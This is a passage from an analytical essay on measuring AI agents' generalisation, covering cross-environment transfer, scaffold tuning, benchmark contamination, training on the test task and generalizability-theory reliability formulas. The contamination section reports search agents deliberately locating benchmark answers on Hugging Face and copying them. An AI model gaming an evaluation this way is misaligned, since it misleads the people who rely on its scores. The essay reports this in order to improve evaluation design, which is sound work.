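Xi and colleagues also measured a smaller shift with the same models. They split each environment's problems into easy and hard by how often the larger model had originally solved them. Training that model only on easy WebShop problems raised its success rate on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%, compared with 81.4% for a model trained on the hard ones. Across the five environments, the shortfall on hard problems averaged only 5 points.

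Training transferred well between some pairs of environments. For example, training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%. Before training, the model tended to paste the customer's whole request into the shop's search box, and SearchQA taught it to search for the key details instead.

Training on BabyAI had the opposite effect, cutting the same model's WebShop score to about 10%. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to rely on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide. But the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%, so reliance on the list can't be the whole explanation.

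Training in a second environment barely reduced performance in the first. After the WebShop-trained model was also trained in TextCraft, it scored 82.5% in TextCraft and 86.3% in WebShop, down from 86.5%. A developer can therefore extend an agent's coverage one environment at a time, but Chollet would still call this local generalisation.

### New tasks and new apps

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) repeats the same tasks in familiar and new phone apps, which Mind2Web doesn't do for websites. It tested 13 agents on two sets of task templates. One set came from AndroidWorld, an Android app benchmark on which several of the agents had been tuned, and the other was written for the study. Each agent attempted both sets in AndroidWorld's own apps and in other apps of the same categories.

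| | Original apps | New apps |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld tasks | 46.0% | 32.7% |
| New tasks | 45.2% | 31.4% |

Scores fell about 1 point when the tasks changed and 13 or 14 points when the apps changed. The averages alone don't rule out that the new apps were harder to use or the new tasks easier. Still, they fit the ranking by Zhang and colleagues, who expect a new environment to be harder than a new task. In the four-level scheme, a new app is only a change of conditions, which is a narrower shift than a new task, yet it lowered scores more here.

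*CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) describes a related test, AndroidWorld-Generalization, which evaluates new requests, new templates and new apps separately. Further training in the target app improved results in that app, but the app was then no longer held out.

### Scaffolds tuned for one subject

Tuning a scaffold leaves the model's weights alone, so the model can't forget anything. So, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, studied systems in which several copies of one model take different roles and send each other messages. A tuning procedure chooses the roles and connections from a few dozen examples. So and colleagues tuned a system on each of six sets of questions and tested it on all six. The tests involve answering questions rather than using tools. These are the results for a method called AgentDropout, which starts with many connections and removes the less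 useful ones, using OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20B:

| Tuned on | Legal | Detective | Multi-document | Science | Maths | True/false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 63.5% | 44.2% | 57.4% | 41.8% | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Detective | 53.4% | 47.9% | 53.8% | 35.8% | 54.4% | 19.5% |
| Multi-document | 63.2% | 49.0% | 58.4% | 40.1% | 65.4% | 73.8% |
| Science | 61.8% | 34.2% | 54.9% | 38.9% | 62.8% | 47.5% |
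| Maths | 62.2% | 47.2% | 57.5% | 36.9% | 63.8% | 75.1% |
| True/false | 0.6% | 0.5% | 41.5% | 0.1% | 15.7% | 72.5% |

The legal system averages 55.8% on the five non-legal tests, half a point short of the 56.3% averaged by systems tuned for those tests. The average shortfall in the table is 2.4 points if the true/false questions are left out. So and colleagues point out a larger drop, from the legal system's 63.5% on legal questions to its 55.8% on the rest, but that compares tests of different difficulty.

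The system tuned on true/false questions falls short by an average of 43 points. Its agents had learned to end with "true" or "false", and in one logged case the last agent replied "True" to a multiple-choice question. With another model, Qwen3-30B, the same method again scored near zero on science. AFlow, which builds up a workflow from a simple prompt, did not fail in this way. Its workflow tuned on true/false questions scored 34.2% on science, slightly better than its workflow tuned for science.

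So and colleagues swapped parts between AgentDropout systems to find out which part was so specific to its subject. Connections from another subject lowered accuracy by an average of 1.2 points, while roles from another subject lowered it by 13.0. Some of the swapped roles were clearly unsuited to the task, such as a "Legal Text Extractor" that attempted a physics calculation.

A good score doesn't prove that the scaffold transferred, because the model may be able to answer without it. The system tuned for law did better on science questions than the one tuned for science, even though its agents largely stopped keeping to their roles. Tuning on a mixture of all six subjects didn't reliably prevent poor scores. With GPT-oss-20B, the mixed system stayed within 6 points of the specialised ones on every test, but with Qwen3-30B it scored 5.6% on science and 7.0% on maths.

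### Tuned scaffolds on new problems

Automatic tuning usually reuses one set of problems many times, and *RRSI* (2026) points out that each round's results shape the scaffolds proposed in the next.

Wang and colleagues also ran the Terminal-Bench 2.1 experiment described earlier with held-out problems. They tuned scaffolds on 45 problems, chose the best version on 10 more, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score over three models was 63.2% both before and after tuning. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4, differences of about one success in 68 attempts. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to severe overfitting. However, tuning and testing on all 89 problems had added only 2.1 points, so there was little improvement to lose.

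*Raven* (2026) reports a more encouraging result with Qwen3.6-27B. Tuned scaffolds improved its scores on held-out problems from all seven benchmarks tested, which included software repair, maths and web research. But these were new problems from the benchmarks used for tuning, so the result can't show whether a scaffold tuned for software repair would help with web research.

An evaluation can be called "cross-domain" even if it doesn't test transfer between domains. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (Joshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a scaffold with written instructions, or "skills", for planning, doing and reviewing work. Another agent refined the skills separately for command-line jobs, clinical questions, app building and drug discovery, without seeing any grades. The final tests included the problems used for refinement. The researchers reused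 the skills with other models, but not in other domains. With Kimi K3, for example, the clinical skills scored 61.6, compared with 69.6 in the main configuration.

The most informative comparison tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 53 clinical problems, with and without the scaffold. The scaffold raised the average score by 19.9 points, but the median change was a loss of 1.5 points, and five problems accounted for most of the average gain. With the scaffold, 33 of the 53 answers scored worse after a deduction for length, compared with only four before it. Most of the apparent losses were therefore due to length rather than weaker medical content.

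### Proxy tests and a separate final suite

In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent takes the developer's place and has five rounds to choose training data to improve a small language model in maths, science, medicine, finance and code. After each round, the agent sees the model's scores and wrong answers on a set of proxy tests. The final result comes from a separate suite of tests that the agent never sees.

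The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, raised final scores by an average of 2.3 points across three models and five subjects, measured on the version of each model with the best proxy scores. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol raised them by 0.6 points, and CheetahClaw with a DeepSeek model lowered them by 0.3. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and model, the best proxy score came before the last round, so submitting the latest version would often have been a mistake.

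The final suite, called "generalization benchmarks", is closer to the proxy test than its name suggests. Four of its five parts contain other questions from the same benchmark as the proxy test. Only the code part uses a different benchmark, and no subject is held out. In the one run plotted in detail, scores on the new code benchmark rose by as much as 11 points while the proxy score stayed within 3 points of its starting value, so the gain was not smaller on the test further from the feedback.

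The largest improvement was in medicine, where Claude Code raised the score of the model Ministral-3-3B from 23.7% to 38.5%. The original model often failed to end its answer with an option letter, so part of the gain came from learning to include one. The agent's instructions said that teaching an answer format would not raise the final test score, but it did, because the final medical questions used the same format. A held-out test can expose this kind of gain only if it requires answers in a different format.

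Changes in answer style can also lower scores. In one run, Claude Code trained the model Olmo-3-7B on short maths solutions so that more would fit into the training budget, and the model's maths score fell by 20.1 points. In the next round, Claude Code trained the original model on long solutions, and the score rose above its starting value. The short solutions had probably taught the model to stop working too early, rather than making it forget maths.

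### Lost ability, lost format and distance

If a share *v* of an agent's answers are in a valid form and a share *r* of those are correct, its score is *v* × *r*. The system tuned on detective puzzles scored 19.5% on true/false questions, where guessing would get about half right. Unless its valid answers were worse than guesses, *r* was at least 0.5, so no more than 39% of its answers were valid. Grading the valid answers separately, or asking the same questions in the form the system had practised, would give a better idea of what it could still do.

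A format failure is still a failure for the user, but practice with the general form may be enough to prevent it. In *OpenMobile-2* (2026), phone agents trained on both tool calls and screen actions did better with tools they had never seen than agents trained only on screen actions, scoring 27.5 to 12.5 in one comparison and 45.0 to 35.0 in another.

The next table compares the average losses. The phone app figures are drops from one test to another, and the rest show how far agents fell short of those prepared for the test.

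| Change between training and test | Source | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks in the same phone apps | *Same Tasks, Different Apps* | 1 |
| New subject, excluding true/false questions | So and colleagues | 2 |
| Hard problems after training on easy ones | Xi and colleagues, larger model | 5 |
| New phone apps for the same tasks | *Same Tasks, Different Apps* | 13–14 |
| New environment | Xi and colleagues, larger model | 38 |
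| New environment | Liu and colleagues | 41 |
| From true/false to other questions | So and colleagues | 43 |

Agents lost far more performance in new environments than on harder problems in a familiar one, so losses do grow with distance in that sense. But agents lost little on a new subject or task when they could keep working in the same way. The largest losses came when they had to deal with unfamiliar screens, commands or answer formats. The two studies of new environments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so current leading models may well lose less.

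For benchmark designers, this means that holding out subjects isn't enough if every subject uses the same interface, as in OmniaBench.

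## When the training data are unknown or resemble the test

The researchers who trained small open models knew what data their agents had trained on, but a company choosing between commercial agents doesn't, because developers rarely publish this information. The rule for held-out tests depends on how different the test is from the development set, which nobody can work out without seeing both.

Even a developer who has all the training data will find it hard to measure how closely the data resemble a test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) studies pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. It calls comparing every document directly with every benchmark example "not tractable", so it uses a small classifier to estimate which documents resemble the benchmarks, then keeps roughly the top tenth of the data for training.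 A developer can therefore bring training much closer to a test without copying any of the test.

If a model's training covers most industries and most common software, a benchmark designer may be unable to find a domain that is certainly new to it. An agent could then score well on scheduling laboratory equipment either because it is good at unfamiliar work or because it trained on laboratory schedules, and the designer could not tell which from the score alone.

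### Four ways a test becomes familiar

*Exact leakage* means that the test samples themselves reach the agent, as they did through the prompt of τ-bench's official agent. Kapoor and colleagues could confirm that leak because the samples were in a public file. They would have had no such file to check if the samples had been in a commercial model's training data.

*Close paraphrase* means that the agent's training data included a reworded test sample. A training example might ask for the cheapest economy seat from New York to Seattle on 20 May, leaving after eleven, for a traveller with three bags. It would pose the same problem as Mia Li's instructions even if the two shared no sentences. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that paraphrased items get past checks for matching text, and that a test can also leak through other datasets derived from it.

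Developers can look for paraphrases of test problems if the training set is small. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and τ²-Bench, for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Comparing every task with every problem gives about 5 million pairs, which is manageable, but a pretraining set has far too many documents to check this way.

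*Practice on the same kind of task* can happen even if no test samples leak. A developer who wants a high score on τ-bench could build another simulated airline, with different customers and fares, and train an agent on thousands of its bookings. Searching the training data for text that overlaps with the test would not detect this.

*Live search* can supply an answer during the test. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents answering AssistantBench's web research questions came across a correct answer on Hugging Face or in a paper. One question asked which eatery open at 11 p.m. on a Wednesday was closest to a Connecticut park. The agent found the question and its answer, McDonald's, in a published dataset, then searched for the restaurant's opening hours to confirm it.

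In two of the three cases that Kapoor and colleagues describe individually, the agent found the answer but carried on without using it. There may also have been more than eight cases, because a language model searched the logs, and people checked whether a sample of its flags were right but not how many cases it had missed.

Some agents deliberately look for the answer. *Glasseek* (2026) prints the log of a search agent working on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. The agent noticed a Hugging Face entry, reasoned that it might contain the answer, opened it and copied the name from it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) rates such cases as the most serious. In milder cases, the agent finds the article the question was based on, or only search results that name the benchmark.

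### Training environments built like benchmarks

Companies now sell training environments that closely resemble benchmarks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on. It points out that Harbor, the platform for running agents on command-line benchmarks, is also a training platform.

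Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) shows how closely training data can resemble a test. Mercor, which sells expert-written training data, also runs APEX-Agents, a public benchmark of 480 office tasks. Each task takes place in a simulated company with its own documents, spreadsheets, chat and email. Mercor trained an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, on 1,928 further tasks of "the same shape" in consulting, investment banking and corporate law. The model's score on APEX-Agents rose from 16.1% to 27.3%.

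Mercor says there was no contamination because none of the training tasks used a company or request from the benchmark. That is true of the data Mercor added, but it can't rule out contamination in Qwen3.5's earlier training data. The result is good evidence that the agent can handle new companies in the three professions it was trained on. It provides little evidence about the agent's performance in architecture or accountancy, where it had no such training.

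Mercor also tested the model with a different scaffold, in which it worked through code and files instead of the tools used in training. Most of the improvement remained, so the practice had taught the model more than one format. Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose too. A smaller model trained on the same tasks transferred better in both tests, probably because it had learned to rely more on writing code.

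Sellers of training data disagree about what to hold out. Surge AI warns that new tasks from a training environment can't show whether a model has overfitted to that environment, because the new tasks share the features an overfitted model exploits. Surge AI therefore tests its models on three outside benchmarks. But those benchmarks are public, so a model may have been trained for them before Surge AI began training it.

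Toloka's *Teaching a 4B agent enterprise tool use* describes another solution, which is to keep a whole business out of training. Its collection has about 1,900 tasks in eleven simulated businesses, and the one held out is an airline cargo company. This is a better test of transfer, although businesses in the same collection may share conventions. Before training, the model solved only about 6% of the tasks, far less than Toloka expected from the model's published scores on tool-use benchmarks. Toloka suspects that developers tune small models heavily for public leaderboards, but also says that the leaderboard tests are simpler.

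### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, coined the term *training on the test task* for the use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. Examples include adding question-and-answer exercises to pretraining data and choosing the data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores. They assume that this is acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and don't regard it as cheating. But they are concerned that it makes comparisons between models misleading, because a weaker model may score higher if it had more of this training.

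They compared 56 base models, which are language models that have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns them into assistants. The tests were GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To compare newer and older models fairly, they fitted this equation for accuracy:

*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*

*C* is the computing power used in pretraining, *c* is the point where scores start to rise above guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, and *ε* is noise. The number of interest is *θ*, the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same computing power.

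Newer models led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the lead almost disappeared.

| Test | Gap before equal practice | Gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
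| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The last two rows help to distinguish the effect of practice from that of leaked questions. ARC here is a set of school science questions, unrelated to the ARC games, and in HellaSwag the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a passage. Newer models had almost no lead on either benchmark in its usual format, which doesn't present the options as a lettered list. They did have a lead when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Memorising the questions should have helped in both formats, so practice with multiple choice is the better explanation.

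The researchers also gave extra practice to only some copies of the older models. This produced gaps of 9 points on MMLU and 22 points on GSM8K, similar to those between old and new models. Giving all the copies equal practice removed the gaps.

Giving two models equal practice before a test shows which does better once both have prepared. That is useful to a company that plans to train a model for its own work. It is less useful to a company that will use the model as sold, because that company benefits from whatever preparation the developer has already done. Equal practice also can't show how a model would handle an unfamiliar task, because the practice makes the task familiar.

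### Equal practice for agents

The remedy is harder to apply than the results for GSM8K and MMLU suggest. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four maths datasets. Its accuracy on the same test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. In another trial, fine-tuning and testing a small model on GSM8K took about 32 times as long as testing alone.

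Wang and Heckel's alternative starts with one solved example. The model then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers, and training rewards it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. This took 6.6 times as long as testing alone. It also raised the rank correlation between models' results on two maths tests from 0.58 to 0.91, as would be expected if uneven preparation had distorted the original rankings. But a majority vote is a poor guide to whether a program works, and Wang and Heckel left agents to future work. Their medical test, for example, gave the model all the patient's results at once, whereas an agent would have to decide which tests to order.

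Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a test on agents in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. They gave six open base models the first three steps of each task, taken from another model's work, and let them continue alone. With one scaffold, success on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 7% to 38%. The ranking stayed the same after the models received the same light fine-tuning, so the differences between them were not due only to prior familiarity with an agent's format.

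Light fine-tuning may not cancel differences in the tasks covered by the models' pretraining. Qin and colleagues found that the success rate of one of their own models rose from 10% to 27% during the stage that added records of agents at work. That stage also trained the model on longer texts, so the records may not explain the whole gain. Still, a "base" model may already have had a lot of training on agent tasks.

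*Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) compares an ordinary base model with one that had extra pretraining on agent data, after giving both the same further training as agents. The model with extra pretraining scored higher with every set of training data, though its scores varied a good deal from one set to another. On GSM8K, by contrast, the newer models lost their advantage after all models received equal further training. The extra pretraining may have taught something lasting, or the further training may have been too short for the other model to catch up.

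Qin and colleagues also object that fine-tuning every model is expensive and changes the model under test. Their method avoids both problems, but its results depend heavily on format. On 100 programming problems, one model with unchanged weights solved 4% when it had to write everything in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% in a looser format that resembled ordinary documents.

A benchmark can instead supply its own practice tasks. *GDPevo* (2026) has 24 groups of business tasks, each with five for practice and five held out. Each practice task reveals some of a company's rules, and the held-out tasks combine those rules in new ways. For example, one practice task might show that large refunds need a manager's approval, and another that overseas refunds go through a different office. A held-out task might then involve a large overseas refund. *GDPevo* warns that practice tasks too similar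 to the held-out ones would reward copying, while unrelated ones would teach the agent nothing it could use on the test.

When a benchmark supplies practice, the distance between that practice and the test is known. An agent that learns by keeping notes could take such a test even if its developer keeps the weights private. Its earlier training would still affect its starting score, and perhaps how quickly it learned.

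### What each defence costs and misses

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies four forms of contamination by the defence each one defeats. This classification is practical because no single defence stops all four.

*Private test sets* guard against leaked samples, paraphrased samples and answers on the web, but the owner has to run every agent or set up a secure way to submit one. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used the public questions from GAIA and AssistantBench because Kapoor and colleagues had not yet arranged access to the private ones, and some agents then found the published answers. Only the owner can audit a private set, whereas OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after an audit of problems that anyone could inspect.

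A private test set is a poor test of generalization when developers can train agents on similar problems. Mercor's 1,928 training tasks would probably have helped agents just as much even if APEX-Agents had kept its 480 tasks secret. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to avoid this weakness by making its private games deliberately different from its public ones.

*Sets released on a schedule*, such as SWE-rebench, contain problems newer than the models' training data. Maintainers must continually find and check new problems, and small rounds that vary in difficulty are hard to compare. New problems may also closely resemble old ones. For example, a bug reported last week in a Python project still needs the kind of repair that models have been trained on for years. If the agent can search the web, it may also find the published fix.

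*Newly generated environments* make memorised facts useless. *ReSeek* (2025) introduces FictionalHot, which rewrites real questions to be about invented people and places and supplies invented documents for the agent to search. The documents must agree with each other and contain everything needed for the answer, so they take work to write and check. But a rewritten question can keep the structure of the original. If it requires finding a person's birthplace and then that town's river, an agent that has practised such two-step searches will still have an advantage.

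*Developer disclosure* is the only one of these defences that could reveal training on the same kind of task. Developers also have the most reason to resist it, since training data can be expensive and commercially valuable. Outsiders usually can't verify a statement about private data, and a company that builds on someone else's model can only disclose its own part. A list of the benchmarks and kinds of environment used in training would reveal less than the data itself, and would be more informative to a buyer than an assurance that no test samples leaked.

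Testers need a separate defence against agents finding the answers during a test. They can block websites that host the benchmark, but copies may turn up elsewhere, as they did in papers. They can also read the logs afterwards and reject affected results. However, logs of long jobs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and Kapoor and colleagues warn that even automated analysis may miss important behaviour.

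### Covered work and unforeseen work

If designers cannot be certain that any domain is unseen, they could stop trying to hold one out. On this view, customers are buying the results of wide training. A law firm wants an agent that drafts contracts well and has no reason to mind that the developer trained it on thousands of contracts. A test in a field chosen for its obscurity would not measure how well the agent does the firm's work, and developers would train for that field if it became important.

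The opposing view is that nobody can list all of an agent's future work, so a buyer most needs to know how it handles jobs it hasn't practised. Chollet's developer-aware standard rests on this idea, and animal psychologists follow a similar principle. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which gives AI systems tests modelled on those for animals, notes that researchers interpret an animal's success in light of its previous training and familiarity with the set-up. An animal that has practised a puzzle may solve it without the ability the puzzle was meant to test.

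How much this matters to a buyer depends on how often unforeseen work comes up. Suppose one agent completes 90% of covered jobs and 30% of unforeseen ones, while another completes 80% and 70%. If a share *u* of the jobs is unforeseen, their overall success rates are 90 − 60*u* and 80 − 10*u* per cent. The first agent is the better choice when *u* is below 0.2, provided that failures on unforeseen jobs do no more harm than other failures. They may well do more, because nobody will have set up checks for them.

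Training on a wide range of tasks could also directly improve a model's performance on unforeseen work. Mercor's gain on Terminal-Bench is weak evidence of this, because the training used office tasks and the test used command-line tasks. But the model's original developer may have trained it for command-line work, in which case Mercor's training could have strengthened a skill the model already had. Small models showed little transfer between environments, though larger ones may do better.

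Testing unforeseen work is expensive and often imprecise. Kapoor and colleagues propose giving agents a few long, real jobs and closely studying what they do. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, with one avoidable intervention after it forgot where some credentials were stored. The trial cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent checking whether Apple had finished its review. The trial shows that an agent can do the whole job, but a single attempt gives no success rate. The model may also have trained on similar apps, so a real job isn't necessarily new to it.

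One weakness in the case for ignoring held-out domains is that it assumes buyers know which work the training covered. If the developer doesn't say, a law firm can't tell whether its contracts are covered or only resemble work that is. The firm can soundly test the agent for its present work by using recent contracts that were never published. For work it can't yet foresee, it would still need evidence from jobs that the developer is known not to have prepared for.

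## How many domains and tasks a broad claim needs

A law firm might test two agents on 1,000 jobs in laboratory scheduling, a field that neither developer had prepared for. The scores would show quite precisely which agent schedules laboratories better. They would be much weaker evidence about which one to trust with insurance claims or building plans, because an agent can be unusually good or bad at scheduling, and that affects all 1,000 jobs. Another 1,000 scheduling jobs would not help support a claim about work in general, because the test would still sample only one domain.

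### Building the formula

Educational researchers use *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, to work out how many draws of each kind a test needs. The theory treats a person's score as one of many they could have got with other questions, with other markers or on other days, and estimates how much each of these affects the score. In *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) calls each set of interchangeable conditions a *facet*. The *universe of generalization* is the full range of conditions that a user wants the result to cover. For a cross-domain claim about AI models, domains and samples are both facets.

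Suppose a leaderboard ranks several models, all running in the same scaffold, by their average score on *n* samples from each of *D* domains. Three variances (squared standard deviations) determine how far to trust the ranking.

*V*_model is the variance between the models' long-run averages over every domain in the universe. The leaderboard should detect these differences between models, and its reliability would be 1 if nothing else affected the scores.

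*V*_domain is the variance of model-by-domain differences. For example, one model may be better at law than its overall average, and another better at programming. In a one-domain test, these differences affect the ranking in full, so even with perfect measurement the reliability is only *V*_model / (*V*_model + *V*_domain). With *D* domains, they partly cancel, and the variance of their average falls to *V*_domain / *D*.

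*V*_error covers whatever is specific to a single sample, including luck. The test has *D* × *n* samples, so this variance falls to *V*_error / (*D* × *n*). Putting the terms together gives

reliability = *V*_model / (*V*_model + *V*_domain / *D* + *V*_error / (*D* × *n*)).

The result is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between them. The calculation leaves out a domain's overall difficulty, because a hard domain lowers every model's score without changing their order.

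Take variances of 1, 1 and 10, and a budget of 100 samples:

| Domains | Samples in each | *V*_domain / *D* | *V*_error / (*D* × *n*) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

Spreading the 100 samples over ten domains raises the reliability from 0.48 to 0.83, while even unlimited samples from one domain cannot raise it above 0.50. To reach 0.80, the two error terms must add up to no more than 0.25, which takes at least four domains even with unlimited samples, and eight with ten samples in each. If *V*_domain were only 0.1, 100 samples from a single domain would give 0.83. The number of domains a claim needs therefore depends on how much models' strengths vary between domains, and that variation has to be measured.

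The same 100 samples are excellent evidence for a claim about the tested domain alone. The model's particular strength in that domain is then part of what the test should measure, so the numerator also includes *V*_domain, and the reliability is (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 0.1), or 0.95. Brennan gives a similar example of a writing test with three essay questions and two markers. The coefficient is 0.74 if the questions represent many others and 0.88 if the claim covers only those three.

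### When a new domain costs more than a new sample

By the formula alone, 100 domains with one sample each would be best, with a reliability of 0.90. But each domain needs its own environment and grading program. If setting up a domain costs *c* times as much as running one sample, the best number of samples per domain is

*n* = √(*c* × *V*_error / *V*_domain).

With the variances above, if adding a domain uses as much of the budget as 40 samples, *n* is √(40 × 10) = 20. A budget equal to 600 samples then covers ten domains with 20 samples each and gives a reliability of 0.87. With one sample per domain, the same budget would cover only 14 domains and give a reliability of 0.56.

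Designers of medical exams have reached a similar compromise. *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to writing one kind of medical exam, warns that success on one case poorly predicts success on another, so exams must sample cases broadly. But it recommends about three questions per case, partly because candidates find it too tiring to start a new case for every question. An hour-long exam with 20 cases and 60 questions usually has a reliability above 0.75.

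### Schoolchildren and riflemen

People's performance varies more from task to task than one might expect. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) analysed practical tests of science and maths in American schools and of job skills in the armed forces. Pupils worked out what was inside sealed electrical boxes or which surroundings sow bugs prefer. Marine riflemen set up a helicopter landing zone, performed CPR and measured distances on a map.

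In the school tests, between 48% and 82% of the variance came from particular people doing better or worse on particular tasks. The figure was 60% for Navy machinist's mates and 55% for Marine riflemen. Differences between markers hardly mattered. To reach a reliability of 0.80, the school tests needed between 8 and 23 tasks, the Navy test 17 and the Marine test 35.

Some school reformers replied that the tasks were not similar enough. Shavelson and colleagues answered that making them more similar might also make them less representative of the subject. Benchmark designers face a similar tradeoff. Generating every domain from one recipe would probably reduce *V*_domain and raise the reliability, but the ranking would then apply only to work that fits the recipe.

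### Fifty-four models on nine benchmarks

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to the nine public benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They had pass-or-fail results for 29,923 attempts at 1,117 samples by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate model. Most combinations were missing. Only nine models appeared on all nine benchmarks, and 11 of the scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark.

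To use such patchy data, they fitted one statistical model to all the results. It predicts the log-odds of success, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by adding up effects for the benchmark, the sample, the model, the scaffold and their combinations. Benchmarks can be compared because one general scaffold was used on eight of them and some models appear on several. The fit is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each variance instead of a single estimate.

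Scaffolds are a third facet, because a researcher who wants to rank the models themselves needs the order to hold in other scaffolds too. With *S* scaffolds, and each benchmark counted as a domain, the formula becomes

reliability = *V*_model / (*V*_model + *V*_domain / *D* + *V*_scaffold / *S* + *V*_both / (*D* × *S*) + *V*_sample / (*D* × *n*) + *V*_error / (*D* × *n* × *S*)).

The fitted standard deviations, squared, give these approximate variances:

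| Source of variation | Symbol | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between models | *V*_model | 0.61 |
| Models suited to particular benchmarks | *V*_domain | 0.27 |
| Models suited to particular scaffolds | *V*_scaffold | 0.13 |
| Models suited to a scaffold on one benchmark | *V*_both | 0.30 |
| Models suited to particular samples | *V*_sample | 0.77 |
| Everything else, including luck | *V*_error | 3.29 |

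Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of samples over all nine benchmarks, instead of one, raises the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Putting the approximate variances into the formula gives similar results and shows which changes help most:

| Benchmarks | Samples in each | Scaffolds | Attempts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 1 | 126 | 0.45 |
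| 1 | Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.46 |
| 9 | 14 | 1 | 126 | 0.73 |
| 9 | Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.76 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 126 | 0.80 |

Once there are nine benchmarks, the choice of scaffold is the largest remaining source of error. Halving the samples and adding a second scaffold therefore reduces error more than adding any number of samples in the first.

Most of the leaderboard's samples added little to the ranking. Running them all cost more than $47,000. Running 14 per benchmark would cost $8,144, or 83% less, with a projected reliability of about 0.71. Hardy and colleagues also drew 15 samples per benchmark at random, 500 times. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, though individual models still moved by about four places on average. The projections leave out the cost of setting up new benchmarks, so the savings apply to existing ones.

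A check of the pooled analysis used Harbor-Index, a collection of difficult samples from 29 benchmarks, and included the 13 benchmarks that supplied at least three samples. Breadth helped there too, but the support is modest because the check covered only nine models and a few samples per benchmark.

### Rankings of models and rankings of complete agents

Hardy and colleagues also analysed each benchmark separately. The next table compares the reliability of ranking the models with that of ranking complete agents, meaning particular pairs of model and scaffold:

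| Benchmark | Samples | Models | Models, unlimited samples | Complete agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| τ-bench airline | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
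| SciCode | 65 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |

Unlimited samples would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097, which is the gain on τ-bench's airline problems. The gain on Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 samples, would be 0.005.

Complete agents are much easier to rank than the models inside them because each agent includes its scaffold. If a model does well in only one scaffold, that result is noise when comparing models, but an advantage to someone buying the model in that scaffold. A buyer can therefore have good reason to trust a ranking of agents that is almost useless for comparing their models. The reliability figures for complete agents only cover new samples from the same benchmark, so a reliability of 0.974 on Online-Mind2Web is no evidence that the ranking would hold in software repair.

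To measure how far a model ranking survives a change of scaffold, Hardy and colleagues define *inter-scaffold reliability*. It resembles the agreement between two examiners marking the same candidates. For two scaffolds tested on the same *n* samples of one benchmark, it is

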